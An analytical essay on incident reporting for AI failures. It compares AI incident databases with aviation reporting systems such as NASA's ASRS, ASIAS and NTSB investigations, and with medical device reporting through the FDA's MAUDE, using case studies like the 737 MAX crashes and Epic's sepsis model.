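Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate harm from use in a real case, chatbots that encourage suicide or self-harm or fail to discourage it. They found two matching entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024 and 12 for 2025, which looks like a sixfold increase. They then used OpenAI's published figures and estimates of chatbot use to work out how many relevant conversations Americans had:

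| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million |
| Conversations in which the chatbot responded badly | 2.4 million | 4 million |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% |

On these estimates, total harm grew while harm per conversation fell. I have little confidence in the totals, because the calculation applies OpenAI's figures to every company's chatbots. OpenAI also measured bad responses on deliberately difficult conversations, so the real share of bad responses was probably lower. Mengesha and colleagues' own model gave a 59% chance that use was rising while harm per conversation fell, and a 32% chance that the data couldn't settle the question. The example still shows that we can learn little about millions of private conversations from a dozen news-based entries.

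### What people use the databases for

McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that without a shared record of failures, every product team starts from zero and companies repeat one another's mistakes. He says the AI Incident Database (AIID) helped lay the foundations for the OECD's common framework for reporting incidents, and that the Guardian relied on the database's analysis for a story on deepfake fraud. McGregor's *Funding the AIID* (2026) also lists central banks, consultants and educators among the database's users.

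Companies can use past incidents to decide what to test before they adopt a product. *Matching Incidents to Use Cases* (Kornilova, McGregor and Atherton, 2026) describes a method from Trustible, a company that sponsors the database. A language model writes a short description of what each failed system was meant to do, and software compares these descriptions with one of a product a company is considering. A hospital considering a scribe could find failures of other scribes, even those from different vendors and built on different models. Finding none would not mean the scribe was safe, as Kornilova and colleagues acknowledge, because the failures may never have made the news.

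The databases also let researchers study how companies behave. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with what the companies involved had told investors about the risks of AI. In half of the cases, the company had not disclosed the type of risk involved in its filings before the incident or in its next regular filing afterward. The filings covered the relevant risk for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. The databases' reliance on news matters less here because researchers need to know only what kind of harm occurred, not why the software failed.

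Richards and colleagues conclude that the AI Incident Database has fallen short of its original aim of helping engineers avoid one another's mistakes, but is valuable as a record of how companies, victims and lawmakers respond. They found, for instance, that many incidents involving large, easily identified technology companies drew little or no formal response. Deepfakes by unknown people seemed to create the most demand for new laws.

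McGregor doesn't think the present arrangement is enough. He had hoped companies and governments would contribute their own incidents, but after eight years few do. He blames this largely on companies' fear of lawsuits. He wants governments to begin with security incidents, because they already have systems for collecting those and the politics are easier. He advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That could make a company's own products safer, but its competitors wouldn't learn from the incidents.

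## How did aviation get people and companies to report?

In October 1974, a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, descended too soon and narrowly missed a mountaintop in Virginia. United warned its own pilots. Six weeks later, a TWA crew misunderstood the same clearance on the same approach and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board. According to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), there was no system for sharing such a warning with pilots at other airlines.

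The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975. But the FAA also fines pilots and suspends their licences. It said this role would discourage people from "trusting and using the new program", as quoted in *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*, an article from the pilots' association AOPA. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which has no power over pilots, to receive the reports. NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976, and the FAA still pays for it.

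### One minute over Monterey

NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026) reprints a report from a private pilot who was flying alone up the California coast. The pilot radioed controllers at least four times, got no reply, and flew low to stay beneath the controlled airspace around Monterey. After turning to follow the shoreline, the pilot noticed that the plane had entered the core of that airspace, which extends down to the sea. The pilot turned back after about a minute, half a mile inside the boundary. In the report, the pilot blames their own loss of awareness and choice of route, but also poor radio reception south of Carmel, which they describe as a long-standing problem.

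Entering that airspace without radio contact breaks FAA rules, so a pilot who does it risks a fine or a suspended licence. FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) waives both penalties on four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It didn't involve a crime or an accident, or reveal that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA hasn't found the pilot in violation of its rules in the previous five years.
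- The pilot can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they became aware of it or should have.

The FAA can still formally find that the pilot broke the rules. The waiver binds only the FAA, so it wouldn't stop an employer from firing the pilot or an injured person from suing.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes what happens to a report after it arrives. NASA stamps it with the date, and two analysts, who are experienced pilots, controllers or mechanics, read it within five working days. They combine reports about the same event, choose some for closer study, and may phone the reporter to clarify a passage. The reporter's name and contact details are on a strip at the top of the form. NASA returns the strip as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also removes identifying details from the text and destroys the original report. If the FAA later learns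 about the Monterey flight from another source, the pilot can show the strip to claim the waiver.

The FAA promises never to ask NASA for a report, and a federal regulation bars the FAA from using one to punish anyone. According to the FAA, NASA has never breached the reporting system's confidentiality.

Confidentiality does not cover accidents or crimes. NASA warns people not to send ASRS reports about either, because it forwards them to the responsible agencies with the reporter's name attached. ASRS is therefore mainly a system for near misses. If medicine used the same rules, a pharmacist or doctor could report the tenfold warfarin dose in confidence only if someone caught it before the patient bled, for example at the pharmacy counter.

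### What 12,000 reports a month produce

In its early days ASRS received about 400 reports a month. In June 2026 it received 11,992, including 5,792 from airline and air-taxi pilots, 2,022 from flight attendants and 289 from mechanics. The total since 1976 has passed 2.3 million.

When a report describes a hazard that somebody could remove, NASA sends an alert to whoever is responsible. It sent 35 in June 2026, or about one for every 340 reports. After a 2023 alert about confusing markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots wouldn't mistake closed pavement for a taxiway. After another alert that year, the FAA agreed to correct one of two charts that showed different directions for the same holding pattern.

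NASA can't order anyone to fix anything. In the same newsletter as the Monterey report, a controller describes a small plane crossing the path of a jet approaching Teterboro, New Jersey. Neither aircraft was on the controller's radio frequency. "Controllers have been screaming about this for years," the controller wrote. NASA doesn't verify the reports it publishes, but if the controller's account is right, ASRS received a clear warning that others had already ignored.

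The volume of reports also limits how closely NASA can study each one. In an older article, InvestigateWest reported that about ten part-time experts reviewed every report but fully processed only 20% of them. The article quoted the system's director as saying its funding had been flat since 1997.

No one can calculate a failure rate from ASRS either, because people choose whether to report. Reports fell from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet, but that drop doesn't measure a change in the risk on each flight. The reports are more useful for understanding why people make mistakes. NASA says they contributed substantially to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bans non-essential activity during critical phases of flight. Anyone can search the public database, and people had done so more than 420,000 times by April 2026.

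### The data that airlines own

Airlines also collect reports from their own employees through Aviation Safety Action Programs (ASAPs). A committee of representatives from the airline, the FAA and usually the employees' union reviews each report. If the committee accepts it, the FAA doesn't fine or suspend the employee, though the committee can require extra training. The committee won't accept reports that involve crime, drug or alcohol use, deliberate falsification or intentional disregard for safety.

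The Air Charter Safety Foundation's *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview* counts 2,079 reports of 1,458 events in the programme the foundation runs for smaller operators. The numbers had fallen, which the foundation took as a sign that its members' fixes were working. But it also planned to check for "Reporting Fatigue", since the numbers could also have fallen because crews had stopped bothering to report. Its president, Debi Carpenter, said in a mid-year review that the reports let the foundation see what happens in everyday operations (Air Charter Safety Foundation, 2026).

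Crews can only report what they notice. Flight-data monitoring, which US airlines call Flight Operational Quality Assurance, can find events they miss. Airlines copy data from aircraft recorders after ordinary flights, and software searches it for events such as an approach that was too fast or too steep. Because the recorders run on every flight, the airline can also calculate what share of flights had each kind of event.

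The airline owns this data, but its agreements with pilots restrict how the airline can use it. Typically only a few people, often including a union representative known as a gatekeeper, can link a flight to its crew. The gatekeeper might phone a captain to ask why an approach was so steep and pass on the explanation without the captain's name. Under its own regulations, the FAA can't use data from an approved programme to punish the airline or its staff, except for criminal or deliberate acts. IFALPA's *AI in civil aviation*, a position paper from pilots' associations, stresses that crews consented to monitoring on the basis that the data would be confidential and used only for safety. The associations raise this because companies may want to train AI on the same data.

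In 2007 the FAA and the airlines began pooling these records in a programme called Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS). MITRE, the nonprofit that later launched AI Incident Sharing, holds the data under agreements with the airlines. It combines their crew reports and flight data with other records, such as radar tracks and weather. A board of government and industry members decides what to study. Participants see industry-wide results, and an airline can compare its own figures with the total but not with a named competitor's.

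Suppose forty airlines each have two unstable approaches a month to the same runway. Each airline might blame its own crews and retrain them. Together they have eighty a month, which suggests a fault in the approach procedure that retraining would not fix. Forty hospitals that each have one dropped decimal point face the same problem, but they have no organisation in MITRE's position to add up their cases.

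| Scheme | Source of the data | Holder | What the FAA can't do |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASRS | Anyone involved in aviation | NASA | Obtain the report or use it to punish someone |
| Crew reports (ASAP) | Airline employees | The airline | Fine or suspend an employee over an accepted report |
| Flight-data monitoring | Aircraft recorders | The airline | Use it for punishment, except for criminal or deliberate acts |
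| ASIAS | Airlines' crew reports and flight data, plus public records | MITRE | See which airline a result came from |

This secrecy limits who can use the data. In 2013 the US transport department's inspector general found that FAA inspectors had only limited access to ASIAS. An inspector responsible for a particular airline needs to know about that airline's problems, but the airlines agreed to share that information only without their names. Passengers can't use ASIAS to choose a safer airline either.

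### Investigators without the power to punish

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty that created the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), sets different rules for crashes. The country where the accident happened normally leads the investigation. The countries that registered, designed and built the aircraft can send representatives, as can the airline's home country. The annex makes preventing accidents the investigation's sole purpose and expressly excludes apportioning blame or liability. Investigators should send out a preliminary report within 30 days.

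In the US, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) leads these investigations. It is independent of the regulator, the FAA, and can only make recommendations, so it can criticise the FAA's decisions without having to defend them. The FAA, the airline, the manufacturer and the unions usually supply technical experts. The NTSB excludes lawyers, insurers and claimants from this group and writes the conclusions itself.

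US law bars any part of an NTSB accident report from evidence in a damages suit, but NTSB regulations apply the bar only to the board's own report, which includes its conclusions about the probable cause, and not to its investigators' factual reports. A victim's family can use facts from the flight recorders, but has to hire its own expert to argue about what caused the crash. Schwarcz and colleagues' proposal for cybersecurity would make a similar distinction.

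The bar doesn't make an airline's or manufacturer's internal documents inadmissible. Airlines may have less to fear from these documents than AI companies do, because passengers on most international flights don't have to prove negligence. Under the Montreal Convention, the airline must pay for a passenger's death or injury up to a set limit, whether or not it was careless. To avoid paying more than that, it must show that it wasn't at fault.

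The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) goes further and requires people to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety, including near misses. Individuals, including pilots, controllers and the engineers who design, build and maintain aircraft, must report within 72 hours. They normally report to their employer, which then has 72 hours to notify the authorities. If the employer finds a real or potential safety risk, it must also send them preliminary results of its analysis within 30 days and, in principle, final results within three months.

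In return, the regulation restricts punishment. Governments generally can't take action over an unintended breach that they know about only because somebody reported it, and employers can't retaliate against the person who reported it. The protection doesn't cover wilful misconduct or a very serious disregard of an obvious risk. Safety specialists call this balance a "just culture". *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022) recommends it for AI and describes it as a way to combine safety with accountability.

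Reports from across the EU go into a shared database, the European Central Repository. Sorting them takes so much work that the EU's aviation safety agency (EASA) is developing AI tools to help. Its *AI for Safety Data Management* describes models that would extract the topic of each report, summarise it and send it to the right expert.

### How much safer did reporting make flying?

In 1997 a White House commission set the goal of cutting the US airlines' fatal accident rate by 80% within ten years. The FAA, airlines, manufacturers and unions formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to pursue it. The team calculated that by 2008 the risk of dying on a US commercial flight had fallen by 83%. It then set out to halve the remaining risk by 2025. From February 2009 until January 2025, no US passenger airline had an accident that killed more than one person.

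Voluntary reporting can't account for most of the 83%, because ASRS was already about two decades old when the period began and ASIAS started only a year before it ended. The team's early work relied mainly on published accident investigations, which it used to identify common types of crash, such as flying a working aircraft into the ground, and to choose countermeasures. Airlines were also adopting better terrain-warning systems, better simulators and more reliable engines.

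Yearly deaths also depend on chance, because a handful of crashes determines the total. BriefGlance's *Crowded Skies* (2026) reports that airliner accidents fell from 140 in 2024 to 101 in 2025, while deaths rose from 268 to more than 400.

There is good evidence that individual reports led to specific repairs, such as repainting the X in Los Angeles. The total effect is much harder to measure, and NASA concedes that the accidents it has prevented are "unknowable".

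### The 737 MAX

On 28 October 2018, software on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The crew switched off the motor that moves the tail's stabiliser and flew on to Jakarta. Indonesian investigators later found that the crew had left important details out of the maintenance log, including what they had done to regain control. On 29 October, a different crew took off in the same aircraft, had the same malfunction and crashed, killing all 189 people on board.

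Information then spread quickly. Within ten days Boeing and the FAA had told pilots around the world how to respond to the malfunction, though neither notice named MCAS, the software that caused it. Indonesia published its preliminary findings within a month. On 3 December the FAA estimated in an internal analysis that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software, judging that pilots who had read the notices could handle a malfunction. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed after the same software activated, killing 157 people.

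More reporting would probably not have prevented the second crash, because the FAA already knew the cause and had estimated the risk. It overestimated how reliably a crew could diagnose the problem in a few seconds while several other warnings were going off. Better information before the first crash might have helped more. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, which led the agency to leave the software out of its training requirements. *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* uses Boeing to argue that a company's own culture can defeat the safety culture of its industry.

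### The collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter collided with an American Airlines regional jet about to land at Reagan National Airport, and 67 people died. The helicopter was on an approved route that crossed beneath the approach to one runway. The NTSB calculated that a helicopter at the route's maximum altitude of 200 feet could pass only about 75 feet below a landing plane.

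The NTSB searched existing records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner near the airport had come within a nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically. In 85 of them, the aircraft were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings in that period, or about 62 for each of the 15,214 encounters. Voluntary reports and FAA data also showed that helicopters had set off at least one airliner's collision alarm there every month from 2011 to 2024.

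The FAA had the radar data and the crews had filed reports, but nobody with the power to move the helicopter route had combined these records and acted on them. In January 2026 the NTSB listed, as part of the accident's probable cause, the FAA's failure to review its helicopter routes and the available data.

PRISM's *SafetyWire* (2026), an aviation safety newsletter, reports that the FAA has used AI since February 2025 to find places where helicopters and planes mix in heavy traffic. At Van Nuys, near Los Angeles, the agency lowered the circuit that local planes fly by 200 feet to keep them away from jets landing at Burbank. Early results showed fewer collision alarms, and the FAA made the change permanent in January 2026. The FAA could have run a similar analysis for Washington years earlier.

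### How far the comparison with AI goes

Many AI vendors build on the same language model, just as many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a fault that one discovers matters to the others. Since a few developers account for most deployments, a pool like ASIAS could cover most AI use with fewer members than the airlines needed. However, it would lack data on what happened to patients unless hospitals also joined.

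*Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), which introduced the AI Incident Database, took aviation's databases as a model but warned that aviation accidents share a well-defined setting, while AI can be used anywhere. A single language model might write a clinic note, answer a customer and edit computer code within a second. Wei and Heim add that models may reveal new capabilities after release and so cause types of incident that nobody anticipated. An AI incident form with fixed categories, like aviation's categories for runway incursions and near collisions, would soon be out of date.

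Aircraft also change slowly, and regulators approve significant design changes, so a lesson about the 737 can stay useful for decades. An AI developer can replace a model overnight, and then nobody may know whether a report about the old version still applies. But a developer that finds the cause of the missing decimal point can also correct it in every vendor's product at once, while airlines may need years to refit a fleet.

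Aviation and AI may differ most in who reports. Pilots, controllers and mechanics are trained to recognise when something has gone wrong, and pilots could themselves die in a crash. They also hold licences that the FAA can suspend, so its waiver gives them a reason to report. An engineer at an AI developer has no such licence and mainly fears dismissal or a lawsuit over confidential information. A similar waiver would protect against neither. A doctor who uses an AI scribe has a licence but may not notice its errors.

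vivaero (2025), in *flying is safe thanks to data*, an aviation blog, proposes an AI equivalent of the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, along with a report button in every AI product. The button would make reporting easy for ordinary users. It would collect many complaints from people who can't tell what went wrong, though, and would miss errors that look correct, such as a neatly written note for 10 mg. Those call for something closer to flight-data monitoring, in which somebody routinely checks a sample of notes against the recordings. US airliners must carry recorders that keep at least the last 25 hours of flight data, while an AI customer with zero data retention may have no record at all.

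The legal scholar Michael Chatzipanagiotis argues in a 2026 article that the EU should bring aviation's principles into its AI Act. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) summarises this as a call to separate the reporting of incidents from liability for them and to set up independent authorities to investigate. Ansari adds that when operators, regulators and investigators aren't separate institutions, companies tend to suppress reports or regulators to politicise them.

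The argument addresses a real weakness in the AI Act, which requires companies to report serious incidents to national authorities that can also penalise them. The FAA gave up that combination of roles in 1976 so that pilots would trust the reporting system. An independent investigator could also criticise a regulator's choices, as the NTSB did after the Washington collision.

Separating reporting from liability is harder to copy. ASRS protects individuals who make unintended mistakes when nobody has been hurt, but it forwards accident reports with the reporter's name attached. Under the AI Act, companies report serious incidents, many of which have injured someone. Giving those companies the same protection would take evidence away from the people they harmed. The American compromise for accident reports fits better, because it keeps investigators' conclusions out of a trial but lets victims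 use the facts. For an AI failure, those facts would be the logs, and the law would have to make companies keep them, as it does with flight recorders.

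## What has medicine learned from reports of harm, including harm from AI?

NASA passes accident reports on to other agencies, but the main US reporting system for medical devices is built around deaths and injuries. A device can be anything from a scalpel to software that looks for strokes on brain scans. FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who has to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, when one may have hurt somebody:

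| Who reports | What happened | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manufacturer** | Death, serious injury, or a malfunction likely to cause either if it recurred | FDA | 30 days |
| **Manufacturer** | An event that needs action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial public harm | FDA | 5 working days |
| **Importer** | Death or serious injury | FDA and the manufacturer | 30 days |
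| **Importer** | Malfunction of the same kind | The manufacturer | 30 days |
| **Hospital** | Death | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| **Hospital** | Serious injury | The manufacturer, or FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| **Hospital** | Malfunction without serious injury | Nobody, unless it volunteers | None |

The hospital rules also apply to nursing homes and outpatient centres, but not to doctors' offices.

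The manufacturer's duty to report malfunctions covers some near misses. If software misses a stroke on a scan but the radiologist spots it, the hospital doesn't have to tell anyone. The manufacturer has to report the miss only if it finds out and a repeat of the malfunction would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. Nobody would have to report the warfarin error to the FDA, because software that only drafts clinic notes generally isn't a medical device under US law.

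The FDA publishes the reports in its MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience) database. According to FDA's *MDR Data Files*, the agency receives more than two million a year. Before releasing them, it removes trade secrets, patients' private details, and the identity of the hospital and of whoever made the report. If a hospital, an importer, a manufacturer and a member of the public all report the same event, MAUDE holds four records of it. *A Medical Device Manufacturer's First Introduction* (Boldrick and Fitzgerald, 2026) notes that a search covers only the previous ten years and returns at most 500 records.

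### The missing stapler reports

Douglas Kwazneski was helping another surgeon remove an appendix in Pittsburgh when the surgical stapler, which cuts and seals tissue, locked up. He looked for similar cases in MAUDE and found none. But when he surveyed leading surgeons, more than two-thirds said they had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

KFF Health News' *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices* explained the discrepancy in 2019. For about two decades, the FDA had let some manufacturers send it periodic spreadsheets of well-known problems instead of individual reports. These "alternative summary reports" didn't appear in MAUDE, the public database. In 2016, MAUDE received 84 reports of stapler injuries or malfunctions, while the hidden database received nearly 10,000. Robert Califf, who had run the FDA until 2017, told the reporters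 he had never heard of the programme.

The FDA started the programme because thousands of reports were arriving each month and only about 15 people had to review them. Larry Kessler, a former FDA official who helped design it, called reading so many near-identical reports "mind-numbing". A spreadsheet made it easier to notice a sudden rise in a known problem. But surgeons and hospital engineers couldn't see the spreadsheets, and they assumed the low public counts were complete. A consultant to device companies pointed out that sales representatives could print the public reports for a doctor and leave out the rest.

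The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and put the old data online. Shuren, the head of its device centre, said in *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting* that the agency had granted 108 exemptions since 1997. MedTech Dive put the total number of reports at more than six million. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, including 2.4 million involving blood glucose meters and 2.1 million involving dental implants. In 2021 the FDA tightened its oversight of surgical staplers.

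Manufacturers can still summarise malfunctions every quarter for about 87% of device types, but not deaths or serious injuries. The summaries now go into MAUDE, where one record may represent a hundred or more malfunctions. Summarising saves reviewers' time when the cause is well known, but it would be a poor way to report a new fault in an AI product, because the differences between cases may reveal the cause.

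### Reporting in confidence

American hospitals can also report safety problems confidentially. The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 set up a system of patient safety organisations, which collect reports from many hospitals and advise them on preventing repeats. Reporting is voluntary and isn't limited to devices, so a hospital could report the warfarin error, or a wrong dose that a pharmacist caught in time.

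The Act makes a report prepared for one of these organisations privileged. Plaintiffs generally can't obtain it or use it in court, and the hospital can't punish an employee for reporting in good faith. The privilege doesn't cover the patient's medical record or other documents the hospital keeps for ordinary purposes. The warfarin patient's lawyer could therefore get the signed note for 10 mg, but not the hospital's analysis of why the doctor missed the mistake. US accident investigations make a similar distinction between facts and conclusions.

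Hospitals can't always be sure where that line falls. Florida's constitution gives patients a right to see records of "adverse medical incidents". In *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), the state's supreme court ruled that if Florida law required a hospital to keep an incident record, the hospital couldn't withhold it by putting it in its confidential system. The ruling helped the injured patient, but it gave hospital lawyers another reason to worry about what staff write down.

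| | FDA device reports | Patient safety organisations |
|---|---|---|
| **Duty to report** | Yes, for the events the law lists | No |
| **Events covered** | Suspected harm and some malfunctions involving devices | Any harm, near miss or unsafe condition |
| **Who can read the reports** | Anyone, after redaction | The organisation and the hospital, with narrow exceptions |
| **What other hospitals learn** | Whatever they find in MAUDE | Whatever the organisation passes on without names |

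In 2019 the US health department's inspector general found that 59% of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organisation. Nearly all of those hospitals considered it valuable, though that doesn't show that their patients were safer.

### The reports on AI devices

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) examined what MAUDE contains about AI. Its final dataset has 823 devices that use AI and 943 reports from 2010 to 2023. The reports describe 857 malfunctions, 84 injuries and 2 deaths.

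Two products account for 63% of the reports. A bioMérieux machine that identifies microbes from patients' samples has 319 reports, mostly of misidentification, and DarioHealth's blood glucose monitor, which works with a phone app, has 275. The four largest product categories in Babic and colleagues' own table add up to 82% of the reports, so their statement that fewer than five devices produced more than 98% can't be right. The counts don't show that either product is unusually bad, because MAUDE has the same denominator problem as the public AI incident databases, and these two manufacturers may be more diligent about reporting.

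The labels on the reports can mislead as well. Both "deaths" involved people who used the glucose monitor, but the reports describe the deaths as unrelated to it. One "injury" followed a false negative from a heart scan analysis, which the manufacturer traced to a human analyst. A hospital monitoring platform had only two reports, both labelled malfunctions, but in each case it had failed to send an emergency alert, and another such failure could kill someone.

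Many reports also lack basic facts:

| Missing information | Reports on AI devices | Reports on devices generally |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 65% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

(Babic and colleagues give 73% for the second row, but their counts, 610 of 943, come to 65%.) Location matters for AI because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another with different patients. Manufacturers sometimes tried to fill the gaps but couldn't. For example, DarioHealth recorded that one customer had refused to troubleshoot the monitor with the company's staff.

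Even complete forms would miss some of the most important failures. Suppose a device puts a patient's chance of having a disease at 80%, and the patient turns out not to have it. The device may still be working perfectly, because about 20% of patients with that estimate should not have the disease. But if it gives the same estimate for 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, it is clearly faulty, because about 80 should have it. No single patient's case proves the fault, so no one has a malfunction to report.

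A similar problem arises when a model's conditions of use change. Babic and colleagues imagine a tool that performs well in New York and is then used in California, where different chronic illnesses are common. It may become less accurate even though nothing in the software has broken. They suggest that manufacturers send the FDA a quarterly update whenever the training data or the conditions of use have changed substantially, and test whether similar patients get similar results. This would catch more problems than individual reports do. But manufacturers can only report changes they know about, and they would need hospitals to tell them which patients actually had the disease.

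*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) covers every AI device the FDA cleared from September 1995 to July 2023. Of these devices, 5.2% had reported adverse events and 5.8% had recalls. More devices had recalls than reports, so companies must have found some of the faults in other ways. Both rates were lower than for comparable devices without AI. AI devices may be safer, but their rates may also be lower because many are newer and their errors are easier to miss than a snapped wire.

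The FDA's problem codes don't help much in identifying AI failures. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) sorted MAUDE reports into the 27 top-level categories of an international coding scheme. Only one category is specifically for software, and it doesn't separate AI from other software. In openFDA, the agency's public data service, 11,850 device reports from late April to late August 2026 carried the code "Computer Software Problem". Another 15,295 carried a code meaning that no appropriate term was available. These figures cover all devices, so they don't show how many of those 15,295 reports involved AI.

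The FDA is replacing MAUDE. In March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, which is meant to combine reports on drugs, vaccines, devices and food and publish them in near real time. The FDA planned to move device reports there in May, but in July The Capitol Forum's *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026) was still using the old database, and the FDA's download page gives the date of the change only as "in 2026". Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the FDA is dropping some event codes in the move. Faster publication will help people spot a sudden cluster of reports, but it won't supply the missing dates or reveal group-level faults.

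Reports of harm may soon matter more. The FDA's *CDRH New* (2026), a list of the agency's device announcements, includes a September notice on exempting some radiology software from premarket notification, the step at which the FDA usually reviews such products. If the agency reviews less before products go on sale, it will depend more on reports of failures afterwards.

### A hospital checks its sepsis alarm

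Hospitals can find a group-level fault if they have both the model's predictions and the patients' outcomes. The best-known example involves sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection in which early treatment saves lives. Epic, a large vendor of electronic health records, sold a model that scored each patient's risk every 15 minutes, and hundreds of US hospitals used it.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. The researchers identified the 2,552 stays in which the patient developed sepsis and checked what score the model had given beforehand.

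They measured accuracy with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen hospital stay with sepsis than to one without. A coin toss has an AUC of 0.5 and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic's model had an AUC of 0.63. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* gives Epic's own range as 0.76 to 0.83.

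At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, 18% of the total, but only 843 of them involved sepsis, so doctors would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. In many of those cases, doctors had already started treatment on time. Only 183 of the flagged patients had sepsis and hadn't received prompt antibiotics, or about one in 38.

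Epic disputed the findings. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a company statement that the researchers had used a "hypothetical configuration" with a low threshold, and that a hospital should tune the model before using it. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but the model would have missed even more than the 67% of cases it already missed. The AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. Epic had a better point about the 183 patients. If the alerts had led doctors to treat even some of them sooner, that might have been worth many false alarms.

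The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's analysis was correct on its own terms but objects that it relied on billing codes, which are a poor guide to when a patient became ill. Later tests suggest that the model's accuracy also depends on the hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests in which the model scored from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83.

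Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022 that hospitals can adjust using their own past data. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92. The original model, running silently, scored 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients. Most alerts were still false. With the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the health system.

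Even the 60% figure overstates the model's performance. The researchers followed Epic's advice and left out patients who became septic within an hour of arriving and had no blood count yet, because the model isn't reliable for them. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest means catching about 42% of all cases.

The Michigan researchers found the weakness using scores and diagnoses the hospital already had, so they didn't need Epic's source code or a subpoena. The federal rule against secrecy clauses in health-record software contracts should also protect hospitals that publish such results. But most hospitals lack a team of researchers, and publication doesn't make customers act. Epic reported that 95 organisations, with 731 hospitals, were using the second version by August 2025, while more than 100 organisations still used the first.

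### Did reporting make hospitals safer?

In *The problem with incident reporting* (2016), Carl Macrae, who later studied a fatal self-driving crash, argued that medicine had copied the easiest part of aviation's reporting system to copy. Hospitals urged staff to report everything, gathered more reports than anyone could investigate, and often treated the totals as a measure of safety. Macrae wanted fewer reports, chosen because they revealed something new or serious, and more people with the time and authority to follow them up. He may slightly overrate aviation's system, since NASA's analysts have also had to leave most reports only partly processed.

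The totals from voluntary reports are a bad measure of harm. In a 2011 study by David Classen and colleagues, reviewers searched 795 patients' records from three US hospitals for triggers, which are clues that something may have gone wrong, such as a dose of vitamin K to reverse warfarin. They found 354 adverse events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four.

Federal inspectors found a similar gap in 2012, when the health department's inspector general estimated that hospital reporting systems had captured only 14% of the harm suffered by patients on Medicare, the government insurance programme for older people. In most of the unreported cases, staff hadn't thought the event needed reporting. A follow-up in 2025 found that hospitals still missed about half of harmful events. Many of the missed events were known complications of treatment rather than obvious mistakes,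 and a plausible but wrong sentence in an AI-written note would be at least as easy to overlook.

Reporting can be useful even when most events go unreported, because a few good reports may be enough to identify a hazard. Medicine learned about an older version of the invented warfarin error this way. Pharmacists and nurses told the Institute for Safe Medication Practices, an American nonprofit, about patients who had received ten times the right dose because somebody missed the decimal point in "1.0 mg". The institute advises doctors to write "1 mg". In 2004 the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, put the unnecessary zero on a list of notations that hospitals must not use in medication orders. A vendor that knew this history could configure its scribe to leave out the zero.

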